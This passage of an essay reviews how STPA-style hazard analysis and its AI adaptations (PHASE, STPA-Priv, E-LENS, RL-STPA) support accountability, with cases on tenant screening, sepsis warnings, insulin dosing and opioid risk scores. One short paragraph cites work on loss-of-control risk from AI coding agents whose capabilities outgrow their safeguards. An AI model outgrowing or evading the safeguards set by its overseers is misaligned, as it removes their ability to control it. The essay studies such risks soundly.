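STPA helps less with another of Nissenbaum's barriers, the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it is that accurate, the developers can say that they expected every misdiagnosis. The tenant-screening vendor could make the same excuse if it promised that 99% of matches would be correct and kept that promise. Everyone would have met the specification even though the woman's match was among the 1% that were wrong.

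If the program were required never to attach someone else's eviction to an applicant, her case would be a violation. But no statistical matching program can guarantee that, so engineers will probably rewrite the constraint as a maximum error rate, and her case will then comply with it. The analysts should therefore decide before launch who answers for errors within the permitted rate. They could also require a person to check every match that would lead to a refusal.

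Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability for some harms of this sort, so that the party best placed to prevent the harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. Tracing control comes closest to settling who must pay under this rule, because a control structure is a good guide to who was best placed to prevent the harm. Strict liability would also spare the woman from proving what the vendor knew. However, as they point out, compensating a victim is different from stepping forward to answer for the harm, and the vendor could pay the woman without removing the false match from its database.

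### Blame and learning

Safety engineers in Leveson's tradition worry instead that looking for someone to blame stops people from finding out why an accident happened. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* reports Leveson's observation that any human operators in a system are the most likely to be blamed. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains by hand. Managers blamed worker error. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand, and the death rate dropped.

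*Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors* (Stringfellow, 2010), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, notes that safety professionals have attributed 70–80% of aviation accidents to human error. It aims to help investigators write blame-free reports that encourage learning. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare take a similar approach to the 2006 crash of a Comair flight in Lexington. The analyst starts from the constraint that aircraft must not operate on the wrong runway, then works out why the safety control structure failed to enforce it. Wong (2021) writes in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* that in-depth incident analyses in health care often concentrate on frontline error and blame, and that the same kinds of harm recur.

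There is also a practical argument that people who fear punishment hide what they did. *The Learning Review Framework*, a guide to reviewing failures in organisations, promises that nobody will be blamed or dismissed for giving a full account. It calls this the only way to get full accounts, and so "to fully hold people accountable". By Bovens's definition, this is only half of accountability, because a review that rules out consequences in advance gives the refused applicant at most an explanation.

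In the railway case, blaming the workers protected the managers, and deaths fell after someone with authority over the managers intervened. Blaming the people with the least control got in the way of learning, so the case is a weaker argument against accountability than it first appears. Bovens counts learning among the purposes of accountability, because the possibility of sanctions gives organisations a reason to look for better ways of working.

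Many safety specialists try to reconcile the two aims through a "just culture", which separates honest error from recklessness. A clerk at the data supplier who mistypes a date of birth could report the mistake without being punished, but a manager who switches off a check, knowing that it catches wrong matches, would be disciplined.

The distinction is sensible, but someone has to decide where the line falls. The book *Just Culture* covers decision trees for determining culpability and the social construction of offences, the idea that people make an act an offence by judging it to be one. If the vendor's managers do the judging, the clerk is at greater risk of blame than they are.

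Blame-free reporting also suits tenant screening less well than aviation. A pilot has a strong reason to report a problem even without the threat of punishment, because hiding it could be fatal, whereas the vendor's staff lose nothing when an applicant is refused a flat. A reasonable compromise would protect individuals who report mistakes and make the company answer to an outside body for how it handled their reports.

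### A written hazard list as evidence

Once analysts record that the program could attribute another person's eviction to an applicant, the vendor can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the error. This helps the woman, since companies can be liable for failing to act on dangers they knew of or could have foreseen. But Metcalf and colleagues observe that it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about such dangers.

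Some lawyers give more or less that advice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes guidance from the legal website FindLaw that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible liability in a design may later implicate the company in court. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Pinto, as a precedent in which a company's internal communications about risk counted against it.

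Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, ran an experiment in which almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered car accident cases. The cases varied in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. They awarded larger sums when the company had placed a higher value on safety in its calculations, because they used that figure as an anchor. Viscusi links the result to a 1999 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers suffered severe burns. The jury did so partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes.

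MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the finding should surprise nobody after the outcry over Ford, which had used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an eleven-dollar safety change to each Pinto. An STPA puts no price on injuries, so it lacks the feature that seems to have angered people most. It could still look bad in court if the company had listed a constraint and then ignored it. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that mock jurors' awards also depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

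*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes the opposite view, that thorough safety documentation gives companies a competitive advantage. It adds that when AI companies publicly commit to a safety standard, they strengthen the case that the standard represents reasonable care. By that argument, the lack of a hazard analysis could be evidence of negligence. The paper draws on nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity. Companies in the most heavily regulated of these fields must keep safety records, so the comparison is of little use for a screening vendor that is free to write nothing.

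Disclosure rules written for investors do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study from the University of Bayreuth, matched AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Of the 1,901 incidents for which the company had filings both before and after the incident, half involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms. Some companies may not have known about the harms, so the figures do not prove concealment. The figures are consistent with the legal rule, which has companies disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Under that rule, refusing a tenant matters only if it costs the company money.

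The obvious remedy is to make the analysis compulsory. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends that developers document their risks, that authorities see the unredacted documents, and that courts be able to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. Cockburn suggests that regulators presume against the supplier or operator when evidence is missing, which would remove much of the benefit of documenting less. Plaintiffs would still need access to the records. If the woman sues the landlord but not the vendor, the vendor is not a party to the case and has stronger protection against demands for its records.

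Another option is a safe harbour, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) models on existing schemes. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or immunity, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Reducing a regulator's fines in exchange for this information makes sense, but if the safe harbour also covered compensation, the woman would receive less, or nothing, because the vendor had disclosed its violation.

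### An internal audit built around FMEA

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, describe an audit that a company can build on its own around a hazard analysis. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The hazard analysis, a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), begins in the mapping stage, when the auditors identify who works on the system and how it could fail. They use the FMEA to decide what to test first, then update it with the results. Failures include breaking one of the company's declared principles, such as privacy or fairness, even if the software works as designed.

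The paper illustrates the audit with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Using an FMEA, the auditors find that the booth would disadvantage autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and they suggest more varied training data and an opt-in screen. The other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

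Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA for ethical risks in production-scale AI. Their invented cases show that the procedure is coherent, but not that a company would cancel a profitable contract because of it. Their ranking of ethical risks uses only likelihood and severity. Keeping FMEA's detection score would be better for tenant screening, since applicants rarely find out why they were refused.

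The audit supplies several things an STPA lacks. Product teams must explain themselves to auditors, who can demand documents and interview staff. An "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the files medical device makers must keep, lets a reader reconstruct the main decisions. Managers can stop the launch. This is real accountability within the company. Bovens recognises such arrangements, in which managers are a forum for those below them and actors towards those above.

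But the refused applicant has no part in the internal audit. The company chooses the principles, employs the auditors and receives the report. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the organisation's interests, and present the audit as a complement to outside scrutiny. The word "audit" can hide the difference between the two. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning and can refer to a self-assessment or to a rigorous independent review.

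### Assurance cases

An assurance case presents an analysis to someone outside the team. It consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. When the claim concerns safety, it is called a safety case. Cockburn says one is needed because test results, a risk register or a collection of policies do not by themselves form an argument.

For the screening tool, the main claim might be that landlords do not refuse suitable applicants because of other people's records. The vendor could support it with narrower claims: the program never matches on name alone, the landlord sees the record behind each recommendation, and applicants have time to dispute a record before the landlord decides. It would need evidence for each, such as test results or logs of disputes. A reviewer could object that the tests included too few people with common surnames, and the vendor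 would have to respond or withdraw the claim.

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) combines this approach with STPA. It uses the hazard analysis to build an AI ethics assurance case, which AI ethics experts or regulators then check, and applies the method to software that shortlists job candidates. The method starts from users' requirements. For tenant screening, analysts would need to interpret "user" broadly enough to include the applicant, because the landlord uses the software but the applicant bears the harm.

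An assurance case gives a reviewer something definite to accept or reject, but its author wants it accepted and may look mainly for supporting evidence. People doing an STPA look for ways the system could go wrong, so the reviewer should also see the underlying STPA, including the loss scenarios the company decided not to address. Requiring a case also does not guarantee that anyone completes it. England's National Health Service has safety standards for digital technology, but Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6% of the digital technologies used in its organisations were fully assured.

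Even a good case with a competent reviewer is mainly useful to the regulator or the buyer. For people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, Cockburn proposes specialised bodies similar to employment tribunals. These bodies would have their own technical experts and could obtain documents and order remedies such as correcting a record or stopping a practice. They would also have to work quickly, because the woman needs the false eviction removed from her record before she applies for the next flat.

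## Adaptations of STPA for AI and non-physical harm

If the tenant-screening vendor ran an STPA, its analysts would face questions that never come up with train doors. They would have to decide whether the court records belong inside the system boundary, whether a program that recommends "decline" controls the landlord or the landlord controls the program, and whether the analysis still holds after the vendor retrains the program six months later. Several groups of researchers have adapted STPA to address questions like these or a particular kind of non-physical harm.

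The most thorough adaptation is Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which Rismani and colleagues present in *From Silos to Systems* (first posted in 2024 and since revised). PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes what analysts look for in each.

### Three cases and a pilot

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE by carrying out STPAs of three AI systems. The first is a simple statistical model, a linear regression, that a Dutch hospital is developing to warn doctors of possible sepsis in pre-term infants before anyone suspects it. The second is software that researchers in Canada are developing, which learns by trial and reward how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient. The third is the text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards. A separate study comparing STPA with FMEA also examines this generator.

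The cases differ in how much people decide. A doctor chooses what to do about a sepsis warning, nobody approves each dose of insulin, and an artist uses the generator as a tool. Rismani and colleagues also wanted developers who would work closely with them, so the cases probably come from teams more open than average.

The lead author divided each case into three system boundaries and drew a control diagram for each, which makes nine diagrams:

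| Case | People consulted | System boundaries | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | A machine-learning developer and a data scientist | Preparing the data; developing the model; using it on the ward | 9, 12 and 12 |
| Insulin dosing | Two reinforcement-learning researchers, in regular meetings over several months | Dosing by the artificial pancreas; designing the software; caring for the patient | 17 for the artificial pancreas |
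| Storyboarding | Eight interviewees and 15 workshop participants, including artists | Preparing the data; combining the model with filters; making a video | 22, 16 and 9 |

In both medical cases, the people consulted build this kind of software, so the analysts had to infer what patients and parents value. This may have affected the results. In the storyboarding case, by contrast, artists told the researchers they cared about creativity and access to artistic tools, and the list of losses includes both. On the sepsis list, privacy is the only loss that is neither physical nor about performance.

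After the three analyses, the lead author wrote the PHASE guideline, taught it in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems, and revised it using the students' feedback. The guideline includes a worked example on COMPAS, a program American judges use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

The three cases cannot show that PHASE works better than ordinary STPA, because the guideline is based on them. In the storyboarding case, the lead author followed the original method without altering it to look for social and ethical risks, and still found many. A better test would compare newcomers using the guideline with newcomers using only the STPA handbook. The student pilot could have been such a test, but Rismani and colleagues report using it to improve the guideline, not to count what the students found.

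### Losses and boundaries

Late-onset sepsis begins after an infant's first week. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, even though the drugs have harmful side effects in infants. Even with active treatment in rich countries, 39% of newborns with sepsis die or are left with a significant disability. An early warning could save lives, but a false alarm could lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

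In the first step of PHASE, analysts look for three classes of loss. Safety-critical losses include death and injury. Performance-related losses include wasted time and damage to a doctor's reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover the remaining harms to people, such as loss of an infant's privacy. To find these, analysts consult published lists of harms from algorithms, the relevant regulations and the stakeholders' own values. Rismani and colleagues suggest listing four to six losses in total, and no more than ten.

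STPA already allowed analysts to list any loss, so the classes serve mainly as reminders and don't guarantee a complete list. None of the sepsis losses concerns serving one group of infants worse than another. Fairness comes up later in the analysis, where one hazard is inadequate testing of the model for privacy and fairness, and one loss scenario has the model treating some groups of patients unfairly. If warnings came later for one group, the loss of life or health would cover the infants harmed by the delay, but the hospital couldn't point to any loss that made equal treatment a goal in itself.

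PHASE makes a bigger change to the system boundary. Analysts draw it around the work of developing and using a model, instead of around the model. Rismani and colleagues explain that developers choose the data, the type of model and the tests, but can see and control little of what the model learns internally. A boundary around the model alone would therefore enclose something developers can barely control.

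One of the sepsis hazards shows why the analysis should include the data. Some information is in the hospital's records only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Suppose doctors who suspect it order a certain test, and the developers include this test among the model's inputs. The model could then learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease. It would look accurate on old records but give no early warning on the ward. The team preparing the data can prevent this, but the doctor who later relies on the warning probably cannot even detect it.

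Most earlier analysts drew the boundary more narrowly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. The paper proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which also covers data preparation and training, and demonstrated it on automatic emergency braking. DeepSTPA examines the model in more detail than PHASE does, down to the individual layers of a neural network. This detail is useful to an engineer who can redesign a layer, but the people around the model matter more for accountability because a court can ask them to explain their decisions.

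The insulin case is the best evidence for the wider boundary. When the analysts looked only at the artificial pancreas in operation, they found 17 unsafe control actions, which involved wrong doses, wrong timing and faulty glucose readings. None directly involved a social or ethical risk. When the analysts looked at how researchers design the software, they found that the training environment might leave out patients from underrepresented groups, who would then get unsuitable doses. Researchers built the software partly because clinical trials leave out many of the same people.

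### When a warning becomes an order

In the train-door analysis, the door controller always controls the doors. Rismani and colleagues found that AI components don't keep such fixed roles, and they illustrate this with two diagrams of the sepsis warning on the ward.

In one diagram, doctors may use or ignore the warning. The doctor is at the top and has two control actions: ordering a blood test, and diagnosing and treating the infant. The alarm is feedback. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to use the warning, so the software sits above the doctor and its alarm becomes a third control action.

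Once the alarm is a control action, analysts must next ask how it could be unsafe. The software might raise no alarm when an infant is at high risk, raise a false one, raise a true one too late, or raise so many that doctors stop paying attention. With the other diagram, analysts would consider these problems only later, as possible reasons for a doctor's mistake.

The software is the same in both diagrams and only the hospital's rule differs, so anyone assessing the doctor's conduct should know which rule applied. Suppose a doctor gives an infant unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm. If the doctor was free to ignore the alarm, it makes sense to ask why they trusted it. If the hospital required them to act on it, the managers who made that rule should do most of the explaining, even if hospital policy still describes the doctor as the final decision-maker.

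However, the diagram leaves out those managers and shows only the software, the doctor, the laboratory and the infant. It also omits nurses and parents, which Rismani and colleagues explain as a simplification. Without the managers, the top of the hierarchy is software, which can't be held accountable. Analysts who want to use the diagram for accountability should add whoever made the tool compulsory and place them above the software.

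Real hospitals may also fall between the two diagrams. For example, a hospital might let doctors overrule the warning but require a written reason each time, and busy doctors might then rarely overrule it. Observing the ward would show how much control the software has in practice, but this was not possible here because the model was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors did not use.

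PHASE also partly answers the complaint that STPA treats every relationship as control. When doctors advise the developers on the sepsis model, analysts draw the advice as a sideways arrow, because it doesn't constrain anyone. But the next step covers only control actions, so the table of unsafe control actions has no row for bad advice. Problems with advice can still emerge in the fourth step, where the sepsis analysts found that developers might make technical choices without hearing from doctors in time, and so build a model of little clinical use.

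### Unsafe decisions made in an office

Rismani and colleagues describe three kinds of unsafe control action in AI systems. The first is a malfunction, such as an insulin pump failing to release a dose. The second is a poor design decision or misuse, such as the sepsis team selecting the wrong clinical measurements as inputs. The third results from poor coordination between people who may each be doing their own job reasonably well.

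Coordination was the main problem in preparing data for the image generator. One team at the company is responsible for ethical and legal requirements, and another builds the product. Several of the 22 unsafe control actions involve the first team giving its requirements too late or not at all. If the engineers filter the images before the requirements arrive, the dataset may contain harmful pictures or leave out whole groups of people. The analysts trace the delay to ordinary causes, such as too many reviews arriving at once or the product team not explaining who will use the tool. STPA's "too late" category works as well for a missed deadline as for an action taken a few seconds after a train has stopped.

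This helps with accountability because it directs attention to whoever set the deadlines and staffed the review team. An audit of the finished dataset might find that groups are missing, but it would not show that the reviewers had no time to ask for them.

Poor design decisions are harder to describe precisely. One example is developers choosing an inappropriate threshold for a safety filter. Calling the threshold "inappropriate" presupposes the judgement that the analysis is supposed to support. Rismani and colleagues offer a solution elsewhere in the paper, where they measure a filter by how often it blocks harmless content and how often it lets harmful content through. An analyst could set a limit for each rate, and anyone could then check whether the filter exceeded either limit.

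The guideline also classifies wrong commands inconsistently. Its definitions put them under "provided", but its list of questions for analysts puts them under "not provided". Two analysts could therefore record the same mistake in different columns. This makes the analyses harder to compare, though it doesn't harm the list of safety constraints.

### Tracing a late diagnosis

Suppose that an infant on the ward develops sepsis, the warning system stays silent, and the doctor orders a blood test a day too late. In the fourth step, PHASE analysts look for ways this could happen. Rismani and colleagues distinguish three places where control may have broken down:

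| Where | What went wrong with control | How it could delay the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing feedback between the people who prepared the data and those who built the model | The training data lack a condition that occurs on this ward |
| Model | An inadequate control algorithm, because of a deficiency in training | The developers tuned the model for overall accuracy at the expense of early detection |
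| Use | A wrong process model in the doctor's mind | The doctor takes the system's silence to mean that the risk is low |

Each row calls for a different remedy from different people. The data team could collect more records, the developers could retrain the model, and the hospital could teach doctors not to treat silence as a negative test result.

The causes can also combine. The model might perform poorly for one type of infant, and the doctor might trust it too much. Perhaps neither problem alone would have delayed the test, since a more sceptical doctor would have ordered it anyway. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find acceptable performance and miss this danger.

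They also write that tracing a misdiagnosis back through the control structure distinguishes among the three sources, which slightly overstates what tracing can do. The structure lists possible explanations, but an investigator still needs evidence to choose between them, such as the training data, the model's test results for similar infants and a record of what the doctor saw. The investigator also needs the names of the people who did each task, because the diagram may not show this accurately. In the sepsis project, the same people collected and processed the data, although the diagram shows two teams.

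### Models that outgrow their safeguards

PHASE adds a fourth kind of loss scenario, in which the system's capabilities change but its safeguards stay the same. Developers may retrain or update a model, or people may start using it for new purposes. For example, the hospital might extend the sepsis warning from pre-term to full-term infants. The doctors' training, the alarm threshold and the original tests would still be based on pre-term infants.

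Rismani and colleagues regard such scenarios as unique to AI, because engineers traditionally applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities. The idea is not entirely new, since Rasmussen had already described how organisations drift towards higher risk while their equipment stays the same. With AI, the equipment can change too, perhaps overnight, through an update that ward staff did not request.

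The three cases provide little direct evidence for this kind of scenario. The seven loss scenarios for the artificial pancreas involve poor design, faulty sensors and damaged or badly adjusted parts. None of them involves software that changes its behaviour after patients start using it. The storyboarding case comes closer, because the analysts describe a team that leaves old filter thresholds in place, possibly ones it set for a different use.

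Still, the hazard is plausible, and the obvious precaution is to repeat the analysis whenever the model or its use changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It analyzes AI companies that use their own coding agents, and requires safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times. Under this requirement, a company whose safeguards fall behind must upgrade them or restrict the model.

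Neither requirement helps analysts find out when a model that learns by trial and reward will behave badly. PHASE analysts can write "the software sets too large a dose", but the diagram does not show which patients or meals would cause this. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) splits a task into phases, runs the trained software in simulation, and adds disturbances such as wind or sensor noise until the software does something unsafe. It then uses the results to adjust the software's training. The example is a simulated delivery drone, and the losses are injury, damage and a failed delivery. The same approach could test insulin software on many simulated patients, but it would reveal unequal treatment only if the simulation included the underrepresented patients.

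### Three cases, one analyst and limited time

Rismani and colleagues concede that their three cases cannot represent all of AI. None of the cases involved an AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The researchers expect that mapping who has control would still help with agents, but they have not tried it.

Rismani and colleagues also concede that the results depend on the analyst. PHASE lets analysts include managers, deadlines and social pressures but doesn't require it, so a careless analyst can leave them all out. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. In their own study, one person led every analysis, with comments from the co-authors and checks against the literature and with experts. They would also like industry standards for a good PHASE analysis.

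PHASE also takes time and expertise. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three boundaries in the storyboarding case, a total of 30 to 36 hours, not counting the interviews and the workshop. A beginner would presumably need longer. The guideline's templates and worked example should reduce the effort, but Rismani and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt any such method unless they value safety and are willing to pay for it.

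The most important limit for accountability is the choice of boundaries. Rismani and colleagues note that they did not focus on how companies govern themselves or how outsiders govern them. The insulin analysis lists the medical-device regulator as a stakeholder, but no regulator, court or ombudsman appears as a controller in any of the three cases.

### Privacy

STPA-Priv, a version of STPA for privacy, is older than PHASE. Shapiro proposed it in 2016, building on a version for computer security. In *Privacy Risk Analysis Based on System Control Structures*, a set of slides from the American research organisation MITRE, Snyder (2016) described it only as "one specific method for one specific task".

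Shapiro's method follows essentially the same steps as STPA but renames the terms. Losses become "adverse consequences", hazards become "vulnerabilities", and unsafe control actions become "privacy-compromising" ones. One reason for the new terms is that a privacy violation usually causes embarrassment or distress, which "accident" describes poorly. The method also allows for controls that return no feedback. For example, a company can show people a privacy policy without learning whether they read it.

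*Exploratory Study of the Privacy Extension for System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA-Priv)* (Mindermann, Riedel and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a glucose meter and smartphone game for children with diabetes. The game encourages children to measure their blood sugar regularly and in different places. Doctors, parents, the insurer, the manufacturer, other players and urban planners all receive some of the data.

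Mindermann and colleagues identified the adverse consequences using LINDDUN, a catalogue of privacy threats named after the initials of its seven categories, such as linkability and unawareness. They found twelve, some of which would be easy to overlook. For example, without any hacking, other players might guess a child's state of health from the high-score table, or the insurer might obtain detailed readings because a family returned the device without deleting its contents.

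The catalogue probably contributed more than the new vocabulary. Mindermann and colleagues concluded that STPA-Priv needs at least a threat catalogue to be useful, and that the existing literature did not explain how to choose one. PHASE analysts use published lists of harms for the same reason. The four steps work well for organising losses but don't help analysts identify many. Even with a catalogue, people can dispute what counts as a harm. One of the twelve adverse consequences is that parents can track their child's location, which many parents would consider a benefit.

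Mindermann and colleagues were unsure whether the four types of unsafe control action apply to privacy. The types fit some cases well. The device could send usage data too early, before the family has agreed, or share a child's location for too long, after an emergency is over. The types fit less well when the harm depends on what the recipient already knows. An urban planner might receive a harmless-looking set of locations and identify the child by matching it with another dataset. The transfer's timing and duration would be acceptable, so the analysts have to describe the danger through its context.

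The study shows that people can apply STPA-Priv to a realistic system, but not that it finds more than other methods. Mindermann and colleagues planned to compare it with LINDDUN's own method next. Few others seem to have used STPA-Priv. Only two of the 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues dealt with privacy: this study and one on smart televisions.

### Ethical requirements

Researchers have also begun to adapt hazard analysis to fairness, as in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), a study of several organisations where bias is a particular concern. E-LENS, Zhou and Chen's system that combines STPA with an assurance case, covers transparency, accountability and privacy as well as fairness, and turns each principle into checkable requirements.

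In E-LENS, unsafe control actions become "unethical AI actions". Zhou and Chen work through the principle of transparency, for which they list eight losses and eleven hazards. One chain runs as follows:

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | The system cannot explain its choice in a way that all users understand |
| Hazard | The explanation is wrong |
| Unethical AI action | The system gives the wrong explanation |
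| Causal scenario | The data behind the explanation were unsuitable |
| Ethical constraint | The system must not give the wrong explanation |
| Requirement | The system must confirm that the data for evaluating explanations resemble the data it receives in use |
| Verification | Black-box testing, which examines outputs without looking inside the program |

The hazard, the action and the constraint are nearly the same sentence, so those links add little. The last two links are more useful because a tester can check whether two sets of data are similar, while a promise to be transparent is hard to check. Zhou and Chen give a verification method for each of their requirements for this action, which PHASE does not do.

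The examples of unethical AI actions cover only two of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, those that the system provides and those that it does not provide. They omit timing, which matters here because a correct explanation is of little use to a rejected job applicant if it arrives after the deadline for appeal.

Four of the eight losses are missing documentation, for example about how the developers trained the algorithm, rather than harms to anyone. Missing records can make harm more likely or harder to prove, but an ordinary STPA would continue the chain to something a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a qualified applicant losing the chance of an interview. A recruitment tool could meet every transparency requirement and still reject qualified women. The fairness requirements are meant to prevent that, but Zhou and Chen do not work through a chain for them.

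The review procedure is the most useful part for accountability. The supplier answers questions and provides evidence, and an ethics validator comments on each answer. The supplier must revise its answers until the validator accepts all of them. A regulator then checks the result and can send it back. This gives the supplier someone to answer to, if the validator is independent and the regulator has the legal power to insist on changes.

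Zhou and Chen tried E-LENS on recruitment software. They describe the questions and the procedure but report no measured effect on the software or on who reached the shortlist. They identify seven groups of stakeholders, including suppliers, validators, regulators and "AI users", defined as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions. In recruitment, the AI user is the employer. Applicants fit only into the last of the seven groups, visitors and the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out when they map what the stakeholders need from one another.

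## Hazard analyses of AI in health care

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring program, which records who receives opioids and other controlled drugs. In many states, software turns each patient's record into a risk score, which doctors and pharmacists must check before writing or filling certain prescriptions. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to such a score in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*. Researchers had already identified social and ethical risks in these scores, so the team could see whether STPA would find them too.

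The scores affect many people. In an informal search, the team confirmed that 27 of the 51 programs (counting the District of Columbia) used machine learning to produce them. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses also required their pharmacists to use such a score, and many of these states and pharmacies had the same supplier.

Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist did the analysis in two weeks. They had no access to the supplier's software or data, so they analysed a notional system based on state manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal requirements and research that had re-created similar models.

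### Thirty losses in five groups

The team began with about 30 losses and merged them into five groups:

| Group of losses | Examples |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or disability | A patient dies, or lives with untreated pain |
| Disparity of benefits or harms | One social group gets worse treatment or higher scores than another |
| Social or economic injury | Damage to reputation, work or family; violations of privacy |
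| Damage to the quality of health care | A doctor abandons a patient, or can no longer use clinical judgement |
| Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment | A patient turns to illegal drugs, or attracts police attention |

The original list is more specific and sometimes more useful. It includes intrusive questions at the pharmacy, higher insurance costs for doctors, and the possible use of the score in background checks, credit decisions or hiring. Jatho and colleagues recommend a separate STPA for any such second use.

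They derived ten hazards from the five groups. These include prescribing too little, scoring a patient inappropriately high, leaking a score, and abandonment, in which a doctor stops treating a patient.

### From a high score to a refused patient

The team identified seven main control loops and analysed two of them. The scoring software is the controller in the patient-care loop, and the development team is the controller in the data-decisions loop, where the control actions are choices such as which inputs to use.

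The analysis of the two control loops identified 13 unsafe control actions. Four concern the score: the software gives no score, so the score defaults to zero; it gives any score at all; it gives a score that is too low; or it gives one that is too high. The other nine concern development decisions.

Suppose a woman takes an opioid for chronic pain. The inputs on the team's list include a patient's choice of doctors and pharmacies, arrest history, method of payment and even prescriptions for pets. She pays cash, and she also collects a sedative for her dog. Her score rises, and a pharmacist turns her away. The team's tables connect the events like this, except that the last two rows are one possible completion, since the team did not write out individual scenarios or constraints:

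| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Unsafe development decision | The developers include too many inputs, among them payment method and pet prescriptions |
| Unsafe control action | The software gives a score that is too high |
| Hazards | The patient has an inappropriately high score; she gets too little medication; she gives up on the medical system |
| Losses | Untreated pain, worse access to care, a turn to illegal drugs |
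| Loss scenario | The pharmacist sees the number but not the reasons for it, and takes her for a drug seeker |
| Safety constraint | The pharmacist must not refuse a prescription because of a score without first consulting the prescriber |

The tables are much less detailed than the one for the train doors. Most entries only list hazard numbers, without the context in which the action becomes unsafe. The patient-care table has only one row, for the score. The pharmacist's refusal and the doctor's decision to drop a patient appear only as consequences of the software's action, although these decisions deprive the woman of treatment. Anyone using the analysis for accountability should give each decision its own row. Otherwise they will question the software's developers and overlook the person who refused her.

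### A model with the wrong target

States adopted the scores largely in response to the opioid epidemic, hoping to prevent addiction and overdose deaths. Jatho and colleagues' main finding is that the model's objective is instead to minimise drug diversion, in which people sell or abuse prescription drugs or use them in ways the prescriber did not intend. The scores will therefore save lives only if reducing diversion does.

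The woman's case shows how that assumption can fail. Once the pharmacist refuses her, she cannot divert any pills, so by that measure the refusal is a success. But if she buys pills on the street instead, nobody checks the dose or the contents, and she is more likely to die.

Jatho and colleagues conclude that the scores could increase deaths. They cite figures from early 2022 showing that diversion and opioid prescribing had fallen markedly while overdose deaths kept rising. They claim only that this trend does not refute the possibility. That caution is right, because illegally made fentanyl was spreading over the same period and could have raised deaths regardless of the scores.

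There is also some doubt about what the developers trained the model to predict. In their 2023 follow-up, Jatho and colleagues mention that state manuals describe the main variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which sounds much closer to the programs' goal. They could not settle the matter without access to the model, so the finding is best treated as a question that the supplier should have to answer.

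Earlier researchers had already found the mismatch. The follow-up says that this took them substantial work, whereas the mismatch came up in the first steps of STPA. But the team had read some of that research beforehand, so the comparison doesn't show that STPA alone would have revealed it.

In any STPA of a predictive model, it is worth writing down the system's goal and the model's target, then looking for cases in which the model meets the target and a loss still occurs. This check can catch problems like the one Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. A widely used health-care score predicted how much patients would cost, although its purpose was to find those who needed extra care. Less money had been spent on Black patients' care, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. A coding fault would not explain this, nor would predicting cost more accurately fix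 it.

A model with the right target can still flag the wrong people. The follow-up cites the economist Angela Kilby, who built a model from data similar to those behind the commercial scores. Only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores needed the intervention, and they made up 37% of all the patients who needed it. Among 100,000 patients, the model would flag 110 correctly and 890 wrongly, and would miss about 190 who needed the intervention. The commercial scores may be more or less accurate.

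### Too much, too little, and control in reverse

STPA's fourth type of unsafe control action, stopping too soon or continuing too long, doesn't suit a decision that a development team makes once. Jatho and colleagues replaced duration with quantity, so analysts look for too few or too many inputs, or too little or too much adjustment of the data. This works well. Including pet prescriptions, for example, is a case of using too many inputs.

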